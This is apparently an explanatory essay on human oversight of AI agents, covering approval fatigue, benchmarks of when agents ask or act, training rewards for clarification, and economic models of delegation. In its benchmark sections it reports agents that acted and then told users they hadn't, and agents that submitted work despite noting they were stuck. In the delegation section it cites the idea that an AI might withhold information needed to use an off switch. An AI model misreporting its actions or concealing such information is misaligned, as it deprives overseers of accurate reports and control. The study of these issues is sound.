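*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they are needed.

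Auto mode could create this problem. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then she may have seen none of the agent's commands for hours, and she has to judge a session that has already gone wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also write that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later agents will produce more of them.

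The reply is that the prompts were giving people very little practice in judgement. A user who approves nearly everything without reading it is already not overseeing the agent, although the product records that she is. Mitchell and colleagues largely accept this. They count approval fatigue among the failures of current products, and they recommend letting agents act alone within set limits and grouping related actions into one review. But they reject the idea that better tools are enough, because a clear explanation helps only if the user reads it carefully.

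The paper therefore also proposes making some reviews harder on purpose. A user might have to write down her own view before seeing the agent's, or state the assumption her approval depends on. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have staff regularly do the work without AI. The paper acknowledges that users may dislike the extra effort. It would be unbearable on every command, but is easier to justify for a handful of important decisions a week.

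Whether fewer prompts improve oversight depends on how people use the time they save. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, though these users chose the mode, so it may not be the cause. If developers spend the saved time producing more code, each of them will have more to review. The evidence for lost skills is also indirect. It comes mainly from other kinds of automation, studies of AI in tasks such as essay writing, and developers' own accounts, not from experiments that removed permission prompts.

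Mitchell and colleagues also propose that employers plant known errors to check how well their own staff review. Anthropic's tester study did essentially this. A company could occasionally show its developers a fake dangerous request that can't run, and offer a break or training to those who approve it. This would measure how well people review code they care about, which the tester study couldn't. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the results to judge performance.

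## Can an AI learn when to ask and when to act?

People review badly when an agent asks too often, so the agent needs to choose carefully when to ask. It can use an explicit value-of-information rule, but the rule needs probabilities and payoffs for each decision. An agent could instead learn from experience when asking is worthwhile. *The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati (October 2025), describes a way to train this skill and gives conditions under which asking less can't hurt the person.

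### A learned layer around a fixed agent

Overman and Bayati use an already trained agent without retraining it. They add a separate layer that learns when to act and when to ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The choices are the same in the warehouse game, which Tong later based on this one. In Overman and Bayati's version, a person who oversees can substitute another action or shut the system down.

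The main theorem assumes that the AI and the person are playing a potential game. In such a game, if one player changes behaviour while the other doesn't, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a single shared number, called the potential. Imagine that the two players share one position on a hillside, which one can move north or south and the other east or west. Height represents the potential, so each player gains by moving uphill. If each keeps improving their own payoff, they end up at an equilibrium, although it may not be the highest point on the hill.

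A game with a shared payoff is the simplest case, because the payoff itself is the potential. In general, each player's payoff is the potential, Φ, plus an extra part that only the other player can affect:

AI's payoff = Φ + A, where A depends only on what the person does.

Person's payoff = Φ + H, where H depends only on what the AI does.

Suppose the AI switches from asking to acting in one situation, and nothing else in either side's behaviour changes. Suppose also that being asked brings the person no separate benefit, meaning that H doesn't fall when the AI stops asking. Then, by the theorem, if the switch doesn't lower the AI's payoff, it doesn't lower the person's either.

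The person's behaviour hasn't changed, so A hasn't either, and the AI's gain must equal the change in Φ. The person's gain is that change plus the change in H. Neither change is negative, so she can't end up worse off.

For example, suppose the AI's score is 3 points higher if it acts than if it asks. Acting also spares the person an interruption, which is worth 1 point to her but isn't counted in the AI's score, so she gains 4 points. If being asked is instead worth 5 uncounted points to her overall, she loses 2 when the AI acts. One such benefit of being asked could be practice in judgement, which Mitchell and colleagues fear people will lose.

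The theorem also compares acting with asking only under the person's current behavior. In the warehouse, if the operator approves every request, asking her about a hazardous grasp loses the team 940 points, while grasping without asking loses 840. Not asking is therefore better, consistent with the theorem, but asking would lose only 100 points if she treated the request as a warning.

### When their payoffs differ

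When the payoff is fully shared, the theorem nearly restates its assumption, so the hard part is giving the AI the right payoff. Overman and Bayati propose a score that deducts a large amount for each unsafe action and smaller amounts for each request and each act of oversight. The designer doesn't need to know the original agent's goal. They prove that, among the arrangements that never lead to an unsafe action, the one with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither side can reduce the burden further on its own without giving up safety.

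The rarer the accidents, the larger the deduction for unsafe actions must be for the guarantee to hold. With the other point values in the first experiment, the deduction must exceed 20/η points, where η is the lowest probability of an accident under any unsafe arrangement. If some unsafe arrangement led to an accident only once in 1,000 runs, the deduction would have to exceed 20,000 points, but the experiment used 50.

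Two weaker results cover payoffs that don't match. If the AI's and the person's total payoffs never differ by more than δ, the person gains whenever acting gains the AI more than 2δ. If each side's score at every step is within κ of a common score, a switch that helps the AI can lower the person's total by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the weight of a point at the next step compared with a point now.

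The second bound can be too loose to be reassuring. In a version of the first experiment where the two sides face different deductions, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the bound allows the person to lose up to 200 points, four times the deduction for an unsafe action.

The theorem can hold exactly even when the person and the AI have different payoffs, if she can oversee the system only by shutting it down. But one condition is that the proposed action is worth at least as much to her as to the AI. This excludes the sort of agent she would most want to stop, such as one rewarded in training for deleting files she wants to keep.

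### What the trained agents learned

The first experiment used a gridworld, a map of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. The agent had learned an efficient route along dirt paths. Overman and Bayati then put lava across the paths in three places without changing the agent, so its usual route went straight through the lava. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal. When she intervened, she picked a safe move at random.

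The AI layer and the person learned separately, by trial and error. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps with an intervention fell from about half to 28.2%. The AI learned to ask some distance before the lava, where a sidestep onto the grass would open a safe route. When the person's penalty for overseeing was ten times the AI's penalty for asking, the AI asked at about 40% of steps and the person oversaw at about 32%, still with no violations.

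The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user has invited guests to a party that starts at 8 PM and says, "Please grant access to everyone I invited through an invitation email". The assistant has to work out which email she means and when the guests' access to her smart lock should end. Each scenario had about ten steps, two of them risky. Each request and each act of oversight took away 3 points, a violation took away 18 to 50, and finishing the task earned 30.

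In the party example, never asking scores −32 on average and always asking scores −18. The paper gives a score of about +21 for asking only at the two risky steps, which seems too high. If each request with oversight takes away 6 points, as in the paper's calculation for always asking, the score is between +10.5 and +12.6. Selective asking is still clearly the best of the three.

Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), one to play the AI and the other to play the person. They used 114 scenarios for training and 30 for testing. The average test score rose from about −20 to +8.4.

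| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks, before training | about 85% | 40–50% |
| AI asks, after training | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Person" oversees, after training | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The researchers estimated that always asking would use up about 30 points per scenario in requests alone, and that never asking would lose 50 to 80 points in violations. They didn't run either strategy on the test scenarios. Judged by the number of requests, training mostly taught the AI when not to ask. It removed about three needless requests per scenario and added about one useful request every three scenarios.

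These results show that two models can learn to coordinate, but they provide little evidence about people. The "person" was a language model that never tired and whose oversight always led to a safe result. The designers had to specify which actions were unsafe, and another AI model set the probability and size of each loss. Anyone who can specify all this for every action could instead write fixed rules for when the AI should ask, although the trained model did apply what it had learned to new scenarios.

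The scenarios also made missing information easy to notice. At the risky step about the lock, the AI read that the user had given no end time, whereas an agent in real use has to notice the omission itself.

### How often do agents stop in practice?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it, in 500,000 interactive sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Users also interrupted more often as tasks got harder, but the increase was slower.

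Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of stops by reason. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

So Claude stopped for a decision about what the user wanted (the first and third rows) more than four times as often as for approval of a particular action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, Claude probably should have asked. Users made another 17% of interruptions because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

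Users supervise differently as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between two user messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction however they are supervised.

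Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and the data can't rule this out. Claude would ask more questions on hard tasks if it knew when it was unsure, but also if it asked at random and those tasks took longer. The figures also date from when new Claude Code users started out approving each action, before auto mode became the default. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that default for most of its Claude apps on three of its plans.

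Independent data suggest that interruptions are a small part of how users correct agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

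Some of this pushback is ordinary back-and-forth, and an AI model rated most of the sessions as largely successful. But a low interruption rate is weak evidence that the agent asked enough, because it doesn't count developers who wait for the agent to finish before correcting it.

### Do agents notice what is missing?

A test with deliberate gaps can show which questions an agent should have asked, which usage logs can't. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 coding and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. For example, agents had to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database without being told how quick. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps, and they could hardly ever pass without asking.

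The table gives the results for the database tasks, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
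| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The two GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

Many of the gaps appeared only after work had begun. On database tasks, Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could open the database, but 11% when it could only read the task. A round of questions at the start, as in plan mode, would therefore miss many gaps unless the agent had explored the environment first.

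An agent should also go ahead when nothing is missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a contradiction or a broken tool, means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right.

Each pair had one task that called for action and a similar one that didn't. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back in only 59.1% of those that didn't. A model that could do a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other task in the pair. Models were also no more likely to refuse when a task involved changing something than when it only called for a report,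 although a mistaken change usually does more damage.

When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the warning sign. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it hadn't. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) looks for a similar pair of errors in coding agents that run into a fault in their environment: continuing after the evidence shows they should stop, and handing over a problem they could still have fixed.

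Newer models still have trouble picking the right questions. The planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* hide some facts that change the best plan and others that sound just as important but don't affect it. For instance, one van has to be back by 10:00 and another by 10:40, but only the first deadline affects the routes. Four recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an unworkable first plan in 58% to 98% of tasks. When given all the facts, they produced one in 5% to 28%.

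Three of the four models asked questions regularly, but they learned the facts that mattered only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the facts that didn't. On the larger tasks, that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these larger tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

The rules of these tests probably make agents look worse than they would when working with a helpful colleague. In both the planning tasks and HiL-Bench, a broad question such as "Has anything changed today?" gets no useful answer. In an office, that would be a sensible first question and might bring out half the missing facts at once.

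Requiring an agent to ask questions does not ensure that it does the task better. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds phrased web tasks in their own words. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. On web actions with complete instructions, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users answered with conditions that weren't part of the original task. A real user might have been glad to add those conditions, so part of that drop comes from the scoring.

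Better questions wouldn't have fixed most of the failures in that study. Only 17.1% of the cases that lost points lost them purely because of requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent tried to do what the user asked and got it wrong.

### What should training reward?

Suppose a training task leaves a setting open, with two equally likely values, and the agent scores 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Guessing scores half a point on average. If nobody answers questions during training, stopping to ask scores nothing, so the agent learns to guess. Trinh and colleagues point out that standard coding benchmarks have the same problem, because an agent that guesses well scores as much as one that makes sure. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* notes that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, not to work out when to ask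 them.

Adding a simulated user who answers questions, with no penalty for asking, creates the opposite problem. Asking now earns a full point on the ambiguous task, but also on a task with nothing missing, so the agent has no reason to avoid needless questions. A bonus for every question would be worse, since the agent could collect it by asking about things it already knows.

Trinh and colleagues tried to avoid both errors when they trained a model with 32 billion parameters. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also earned the share of gaps it had found. With four gaps in a task, each new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance of hitting a new gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A user might well find that threshold too low, since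 it could mean answering six questions to supply one missing fact.

After training, the model found more gaps, asked a larger share of useful questions and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also made a model better at asking about code, and vice versa, so the models had learned more than which details one kind of request tends to leave out. But every task had several gaps, so an agent trained this way could learn to assume that something is always missing, and these tests wouldn't reveal it.

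Other methods include tasks where the agent should not ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a bonus for asking about queries labelled as ambiguous and a penalty for asking about clear ones. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models with checklists of what each query leaves out. Both require a person or model to identify in advance what is missing. Labels and checklists alone don't measure how much an answer matters, so an agent could receive the same reward for asking about a file format as for asking about an audit.

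The score in *The Oversight Game* handles this better because it gives no bonus for questions. The agent loses points when something goes wrong and a few when it asks, so it learns to ask where an answer prevents a larger loss. This works only if accidents happen in training at realistic rates and with realistic losses. If the training tasks contain no auditor, for example, the agent will learn not to ask about old invoices, because asking loses 3 points and prevents no loss.

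Developers' training choices do seem to make a difference. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from the same companies. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at holding back. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which may explain part of Claude's improvement.

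Agents can also learn bad habits from the simulated users they train with. In a study with 19 people, *From Questions to Decisions* found that after an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Often people said only that the plan was wrong. An agent that practises with such a simulated user could learn to skip its questions, submit a guess and wait for the correction. With a real user, it would often learn only that it had guessed wrong, and if the guess was a deletion, even that reply would come too late to prevent it.

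## When should a whole decision be delegated, and to which side?

An agent that asks for confirmation, even one that asks well, brings its user one decision at a time. By delegating, the user can settle who decides a whole class of cases at once. Economists have studied for decades when this is worthwhile, mainly for managers and their employees. Delegating makes use of what the other side knows, but the other side may pursue its own aims.

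### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about the options will usually approve whatever a better-informed employee proposes, as long as their aims aren't too far apart, because she might pick something worse herself. The employee then has real authority. A developer who approves commands she doesn't understand is in the same position, and unlike approval fatigue, her rubber-stamping can be rational. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) similarly warns that an AI system that chooses which options managers see can gain real authority even if the managers still sign off on every decision.

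Suppose the owner of a company needs a new supplier. The best one is worth 100 points to her, but her purchasing manager prefers one that is worth 90 to her. He gains 1 point if the company picks his favourite and 0.2 if it picks hers. Most other suppliers are so bad that neither of them would choose one at random. There is a 60% chance that she already knows the suppliers well enough to choose. The manager can investigate them, and the effort needed for a probability e of learning enough to choose reduces his payoff by e²/2 points.

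If the owner keeps the decision, the manager's findings matter only in the 40% of cases where she doesn't know the answer. His best choice is then e = 0.4, and she can expect

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 90 = 74.4 points.

If he decides, he gets his favourite whenever he finds out. Otherwise he takes her suggestion if she has one, which is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to him on average. Finding out therefore gains him 0.88 points, so he chooses e = 0.88, and she can expect

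0.88 × 90 + 0.12 × 0.6 × 100 = 86.4 points.

The boss gains from delegating only because the employee works harder when nobody can overrule him. If his effort had stayed at 0.4, delegating would have earned her 72 points, less than deciding herself. His effort also helps her less when she is better informed. With a 95% chance of knowing the answer, she would earn about 95 points by deciding herself and 91 by delegating. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect bosses to keep the decisions they know well from experience and delegate those that matter little to them but a lot to the employee.

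A boss who keeps formal authority may also learn less, because an employee whose aims differ enough from hers may withhold information that would help her overrule him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to AI, suggesting that a strategic AI with its own aims might have a reason to withhold what a person needs to know to use the off switch well. The boss-employee model also implies that a boss can sometimes encourage effort by staying uninformed, because she then can't intervene. That would be a poor way to manage an AI agent, which doesn't need the final say as a reward for working hard.

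Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the employee acts without approval and the boss can reverse the decision later, at some loss. If a reversal itself loses 5 points, she will let a decision that loses 2 points stand but reverse one that loses 20. This leaves him most of his freedom while she keeps control over the decisions that matter most. YoloFS makes such reversals easy by holding back an agent's file changes for review.

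### Why a more accurate AI may not belong in charge

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the boss's own knowledge in this model with an AI. The AI shares the boss's aims and finds the best option with some probability, at no further cost. The boss gives the final say either to the AI or to a human employee, and the other reports what it has found.

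In the supplier example, the same formulas apply, with the AI's success rate in place of the owner's 60% chance of knowing the answer. Her expected payoffs are:

| Chance that the AI finds the best supplier | AI has the final say | Manager has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 40% | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| 60% | 74.4 | 86.4 |
| 80% | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| 95% | 95.2 | 91.0 |

With the AI in charge, the manager has less reason to investigate, because the AI will usually overrule him. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel. An AI that succeeds 60% of the time doesn't make up for the work he stops doing, so the owner would be better off without it. She should put the AI in charge only if it succeeds more than about 89% of the time.

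Comparing the manager's track record with the AI's could mislead her. With an 80% AI in charge, the manager finds out only 20% of the time, so he looks far less capable. If he had the final say, he would find out 84% of the time.

This result depends on how strongly his effort responds to being in charge. If he found out 90% of the time whoever was in charge, the owner would earn 92.4 points by giving control to an AI that found out 60% of the time, and 87 by giving it to him. The AI would then be the better choice at any level of accuracy, because it picks her favourite supplier and he picks his own. So the owner needs to know how people's work changes when the AI has the final say, as well as how often each side is right.

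Athey and colleagues reach the odd conclusion that a company might choose a less reliable AI than it could get, to keep its staff alert. It might even choose a biased AI whose recommendations its staff dislike, so that they work harder to avoid them. These conclusions come from a model with no bonuses or other rewards for effort, and most employers would do better to try such rewards first.

The company can also have a person review the AI's work. *Who Should Do What?* (2025) models a coordinator who assigns each task to the AI, to a person, or to a person who reviews the AI's answer. In the model, people's effort depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a reviewer loses 4 points for each error she misses, and catching a share x of the errors takes effort worth x²/2 points. Her best choice is to catch a share equal to four times the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, she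 catches 80% of its errors, and 4% of all answers go out wrong. With a better AI that is wrong 10% of the time, she catches only 40%, and 6% of all answers go out wrong.

The reviewer gains from the better AI because the effort she saves matters more to her than the extra errors, but a customer who relies on the answers is worse off. The AI's error rate must fall below 5% before fewer wrong answers get through than at 20%. *Who Should Do What?* reports that adapting task assignments to people's responses improved performance in numerical experiments, not with real staff.

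### Alignment, accuracy and reach

Athey and colleagues assume that the AI shares its owner's aims. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should delegate to an AI whose aims may differ from hers, as people already do with financial advisers who charge higher fees than their clients would like. Herrmann and colleagues weigh three things: how closely the AI's goals match the person's (alignment), how good its beliefs are (accuracy), and which actions and problems are open to it (reach).

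In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely, or leave it shut for 0. Opening it yields 2 points on average, so without help she opens it. She could instead leave the choice to Bob, who first learns one of the two amounts that the box does not contain. But if the box is opened, Bob receives Alice's payoff plus a constant that is equally likely to be +4 or −3, and Alice doesn't know which.

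- If the constant is +4, Bob always opens the box, as Alice would have done, and she averages 2 points.
- If it is −3, he opens the box only when he has ruled out the −5. She then averages 1.83 points, because he often leaves good boxes shut.

She therefore averages about 1.92 points by delegating, slightly less than the 2 she gets by deciding herself. If Bob shared her payoff exactly, he would leave the box shut only when he had ruled out the 8, and she would average 2.33. His information is worth a third of a point to her, but the difference in their aims loses her slightly more than that. If his clue were somewhat better or his bias somewhat smaller, she should delegate.

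An agent's reach can matter more than both its aims and its information. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same aims and information, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five. If each available box is equally likely to come up, she averages 0.67 points and he averages 1.9. She would gain by delegating even if she had to give him one point in return. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, because an agent with access to a live database can destroy more as well as fix more. A company can change an agent's reach with a permission rule, which is usually easier than changing its goals.

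Herrmann and colleagues' scoring method can favor delegation that loses money. In a third example, it recommends that Alice pay Bob a $50 fee, although his choices earn her only about $23 on average before the fee. The method counts the fee as part of the loss inside a bad box, which inflates Bob's score for leaving that box shut. Comparing Alice's average payoff with and without Bob avoids this error.

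Letting an AI make every decision requires much more. If the AI shares the person's goals, she should delegate everything only if she totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. The developer doesn't totally trust the agent about the invoices, because she knows about the audit and it doesn't, so she can have good reason not to delegate everything to it even if it wants exactly what she wants. If their goals may differ, delegating everything also requires that the person would agree with the AI's ranking of every pair of actions once she learned what it believes and wants.

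Delegating a narrow task requires less of the delegate. Suppose a forecasting program gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. The program is badly underconfident, and someone who knew this would often disagree with the bets it accepts or refuses. But if her own forecast is only 50%, she loses nothing by letting the program decide any single bet on rain, and she sometimes gains.

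If the same kind of decision comes up often and little is at stake, a developer can try both arrangements and see which works better. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations keep adjusting an AI's authority in this way as they gather evidence. Herrmann and colleagues add that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. For example, a developer shouldn't use it to learn whether an AI can be trusted to delete her only backup, because a wrong deletion can't be undone.

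### Delegating to a person with private information

A decision can also pass from an automated system to a person. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. If the score is high enough, the county automatically accepts the case. Otherwise a social worker sees the score along with other information and decides.

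Suppose the county wants an investigation whenever the chance of harm is above 20%, but the social worker, who has to do the investigating, wants one only above 40%. They disagree when the chance is between 20% and 40%. Xu proves that the county gains by delegating if and only if the worker's private information would always move the estimate out of this range, upwards if the news is bad and downwards if it is good. In other words, the county should delegate when the worker's information can change the decision and the county would always make the same choice as him if it knew what he knows. If his information could never change the decision, he wouldn't need to make it, as in the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game.

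For example, suppose an investigation loses the county 1 point and gains it 5 if there is harm to prevent. The algorithm estimates a 30% chance of harm, so investigating without the worker's help is worth 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 points on average.

| What the worker's information does to the 30% estimate | What he does | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it to 10% (probability 0.6) or raises it to 60% (0.4) | Investigates at 60% only, as the county would | 0.8 |
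| Lowers it to 25% (probability 0.8) or raises it to 50% (0.2) | Investigates at 50% only, but the county would investigate at 25% too | 0.3 |

In the second row, the worker does know something the county doesn't, but he uses it to drop cases the county would want to pursue.

A better-informed person can make worse decisions from the county's point of view. Suppose the algorithm's estimate is 50%. If the worker's information could only move it to 45% or 55%, he would investigate either way, which is worth 1.5 points to the county. If it could move the estimate to 30% or 70%, he would drop the cases at 30%, and the value would fall to 1.25. If it could move the estimate to 10% or 90%, he would drop only cases the county would drop too, and the value would rise to 1.75. The county can avoid the loss in the middle case by keeping the decision, unless a rule requires it to delegate.

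Xu concludes that requiring a human in the loop can lead to worse decisions than full automation. The main example of such a requirement is the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. But Xu models the requirement as a duty to let a person make every decision, and oversight can mean less than that. A supervisor who audits the county's cases each month and can switch off the algorithm also oversees it. The model also assumes that the county knows how far the worker's aims differ from its own, which is hard to measure.

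The county could also steer the worker by changing the scores the algorithm shows him. Xu shows that the most informative score isn't always best for the county. The county can do better by giving some lower-risk reports high scores too, so that the worker investigates more reports. The worker would keep his formal authority but have less real authority. If he found out, he might stop relying on the scores.

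### Choosing who decides, case by case

A company can use a program, called a router here, to send each case to the AI or to a person, instead of delegating a whole class of decisions to one side. Researchers call this approach learning to defer. In content moderation, for example, an AI can remove obviously prohibited posts, while a person who understands the culture and context handles ambiguous ones.

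If all mistakes are equally bad, the router should send a case to the person whenever she is more likely than the AI to be right, given what the router can observe about the case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that to follow this rule, the router must identify exactly the cases where the person would do better than the AI, though it doesn't have to predict the right answer. The more specialised her expertise, the finer the distinctions it has to make. In the extreme, the router would need access to everything she knows, which would make it unnecessary to ask her.

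The rule fails when the developer's advantage comes from information the router can't observe. Suppose an AI is right about 80% of old folders of a certain kind. The developer remembers 40% of them and is always right about those. She guesses at the rest and gets half of them right, so her average is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. The router can't distinguish the folders she remembers from the others, so it compares 70% with 80% and sends every folder to the AI. If it could send her only the folders she remembers, the team would be right 88% of the time, assuming the AI is equally accurate on both groups.

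Training the router on more folders wouldn't fix this, because the missing fact is in her memory, not in the data. She could fix it by looking through a list of the folders and claiming the ones she recognises, which takes much less of her attention than deciding about every folder.

### Combining two judgements

A system can ask both the human and the AI and combine their answers, instead of choosing one of them to decide. Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, A, B or C. An AI has a scan that rules out C but can't separate A from B, so it is right half the time. A doctor knows the patient's history, which separates A from B but doesn't rule out C. If the disease is A, she is left with A and C, picks one at random, and is also right half the time.

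A router is right 50% of the time whether it chooses the doctor or the AI. A system that combines their answers is right 75% of the time. In half the cases the doctor says A or B, and the scan confirms that she is right. In the other half she says C, and the system has to guess between A and B, so it is right half the time. If the doctor could explain that the history rules out B, she and the AI would be right every time.

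Combining the person's judgment with the AI's is less useful when she can only say yes or no. If the AI already makes the best use of what the system can observe, the system can only ignore her answer, follow it or reverse it. In cases that look alike to the system, combining is then no more accurate than choosing the better judge, unless she is wrong so often that the system should do the opposite of what she says. An approval button collects only a yes or no, so it makes poor use of a person who knows something the AI doesn't.

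Combining human and AI judgments can also make a system too confident. Suppose an AI is 80% sure of a diagnosis, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time gives the same one. If they used separate evidence, the combined probability would be 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. But if both relied on the same features of the same scan, the doctor's answer might add nothing, and the right figure would still be 80%.

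Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this double counting in 28,997 image classifications by 145 people. The people and the AI looked at the same pictures. The researchers varied how closely the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy, then combined its answers with the people's using a standard formula. The combined result was never best when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy most closely. It was best under that condition in a second test, which used pictures of skin lesions and a simulated "person" that had only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. The formula works when the two sides have different information, which is also when routing is hardest.

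A single answer from a person also leaves out how sure she was. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, because of this, combining her answer with the AI's prediction generally loses some of what she knows. Asking several people, or training the AI to take account of what people know, can recover part of it.

### How people delegate in practice

All these models assume that somebody can judge when delegating is worthwhile. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, tested this assumption with people who cared about the result. They ran 24 matches of a trivia game in which 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents. The players decided 387 times whether to let an AI act alone and 1,440 times whether to adopt an answer it suggested.

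In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question that became easier as it went on, and any player or AI could interrupt to answer. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong one usually lost 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI between questions, which took away its right to answer for the rest of the game. One team muted its AI after it interrupted with 90% confidence and answered "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ.

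In the preprint by Gor and colleagues, eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active, and the teams captured 79% of the gain that was possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost points. These figures are estimates, since nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had stayed silent. Teams also could not mute an AI by topic. One that was poor at music and good at military history had to be on or off for both, and the researchers recommend letting people delegate by topic.

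In the other part of the game, teams gave their own answer first and then saw suggestions from two AIs. Here they did better than the people or the AIs would have done alone. According to the published paper, they missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.5% of cases. But when one AI agreed with their own wrong answer, they passed up the other AI's correct suggestion 60.7% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence was almost no help in deciding whom to believe when people and AI disagreed.

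So the players were good at judging an answer they had seen, and slower to judge whether to let an AI act without them. The two parts of the game had different rules and measures, so the comparison is rough. The agents also used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than current ones, and the questions targeted their known weaknesses. With a stronger AI, muting too early could become the worse mistake.

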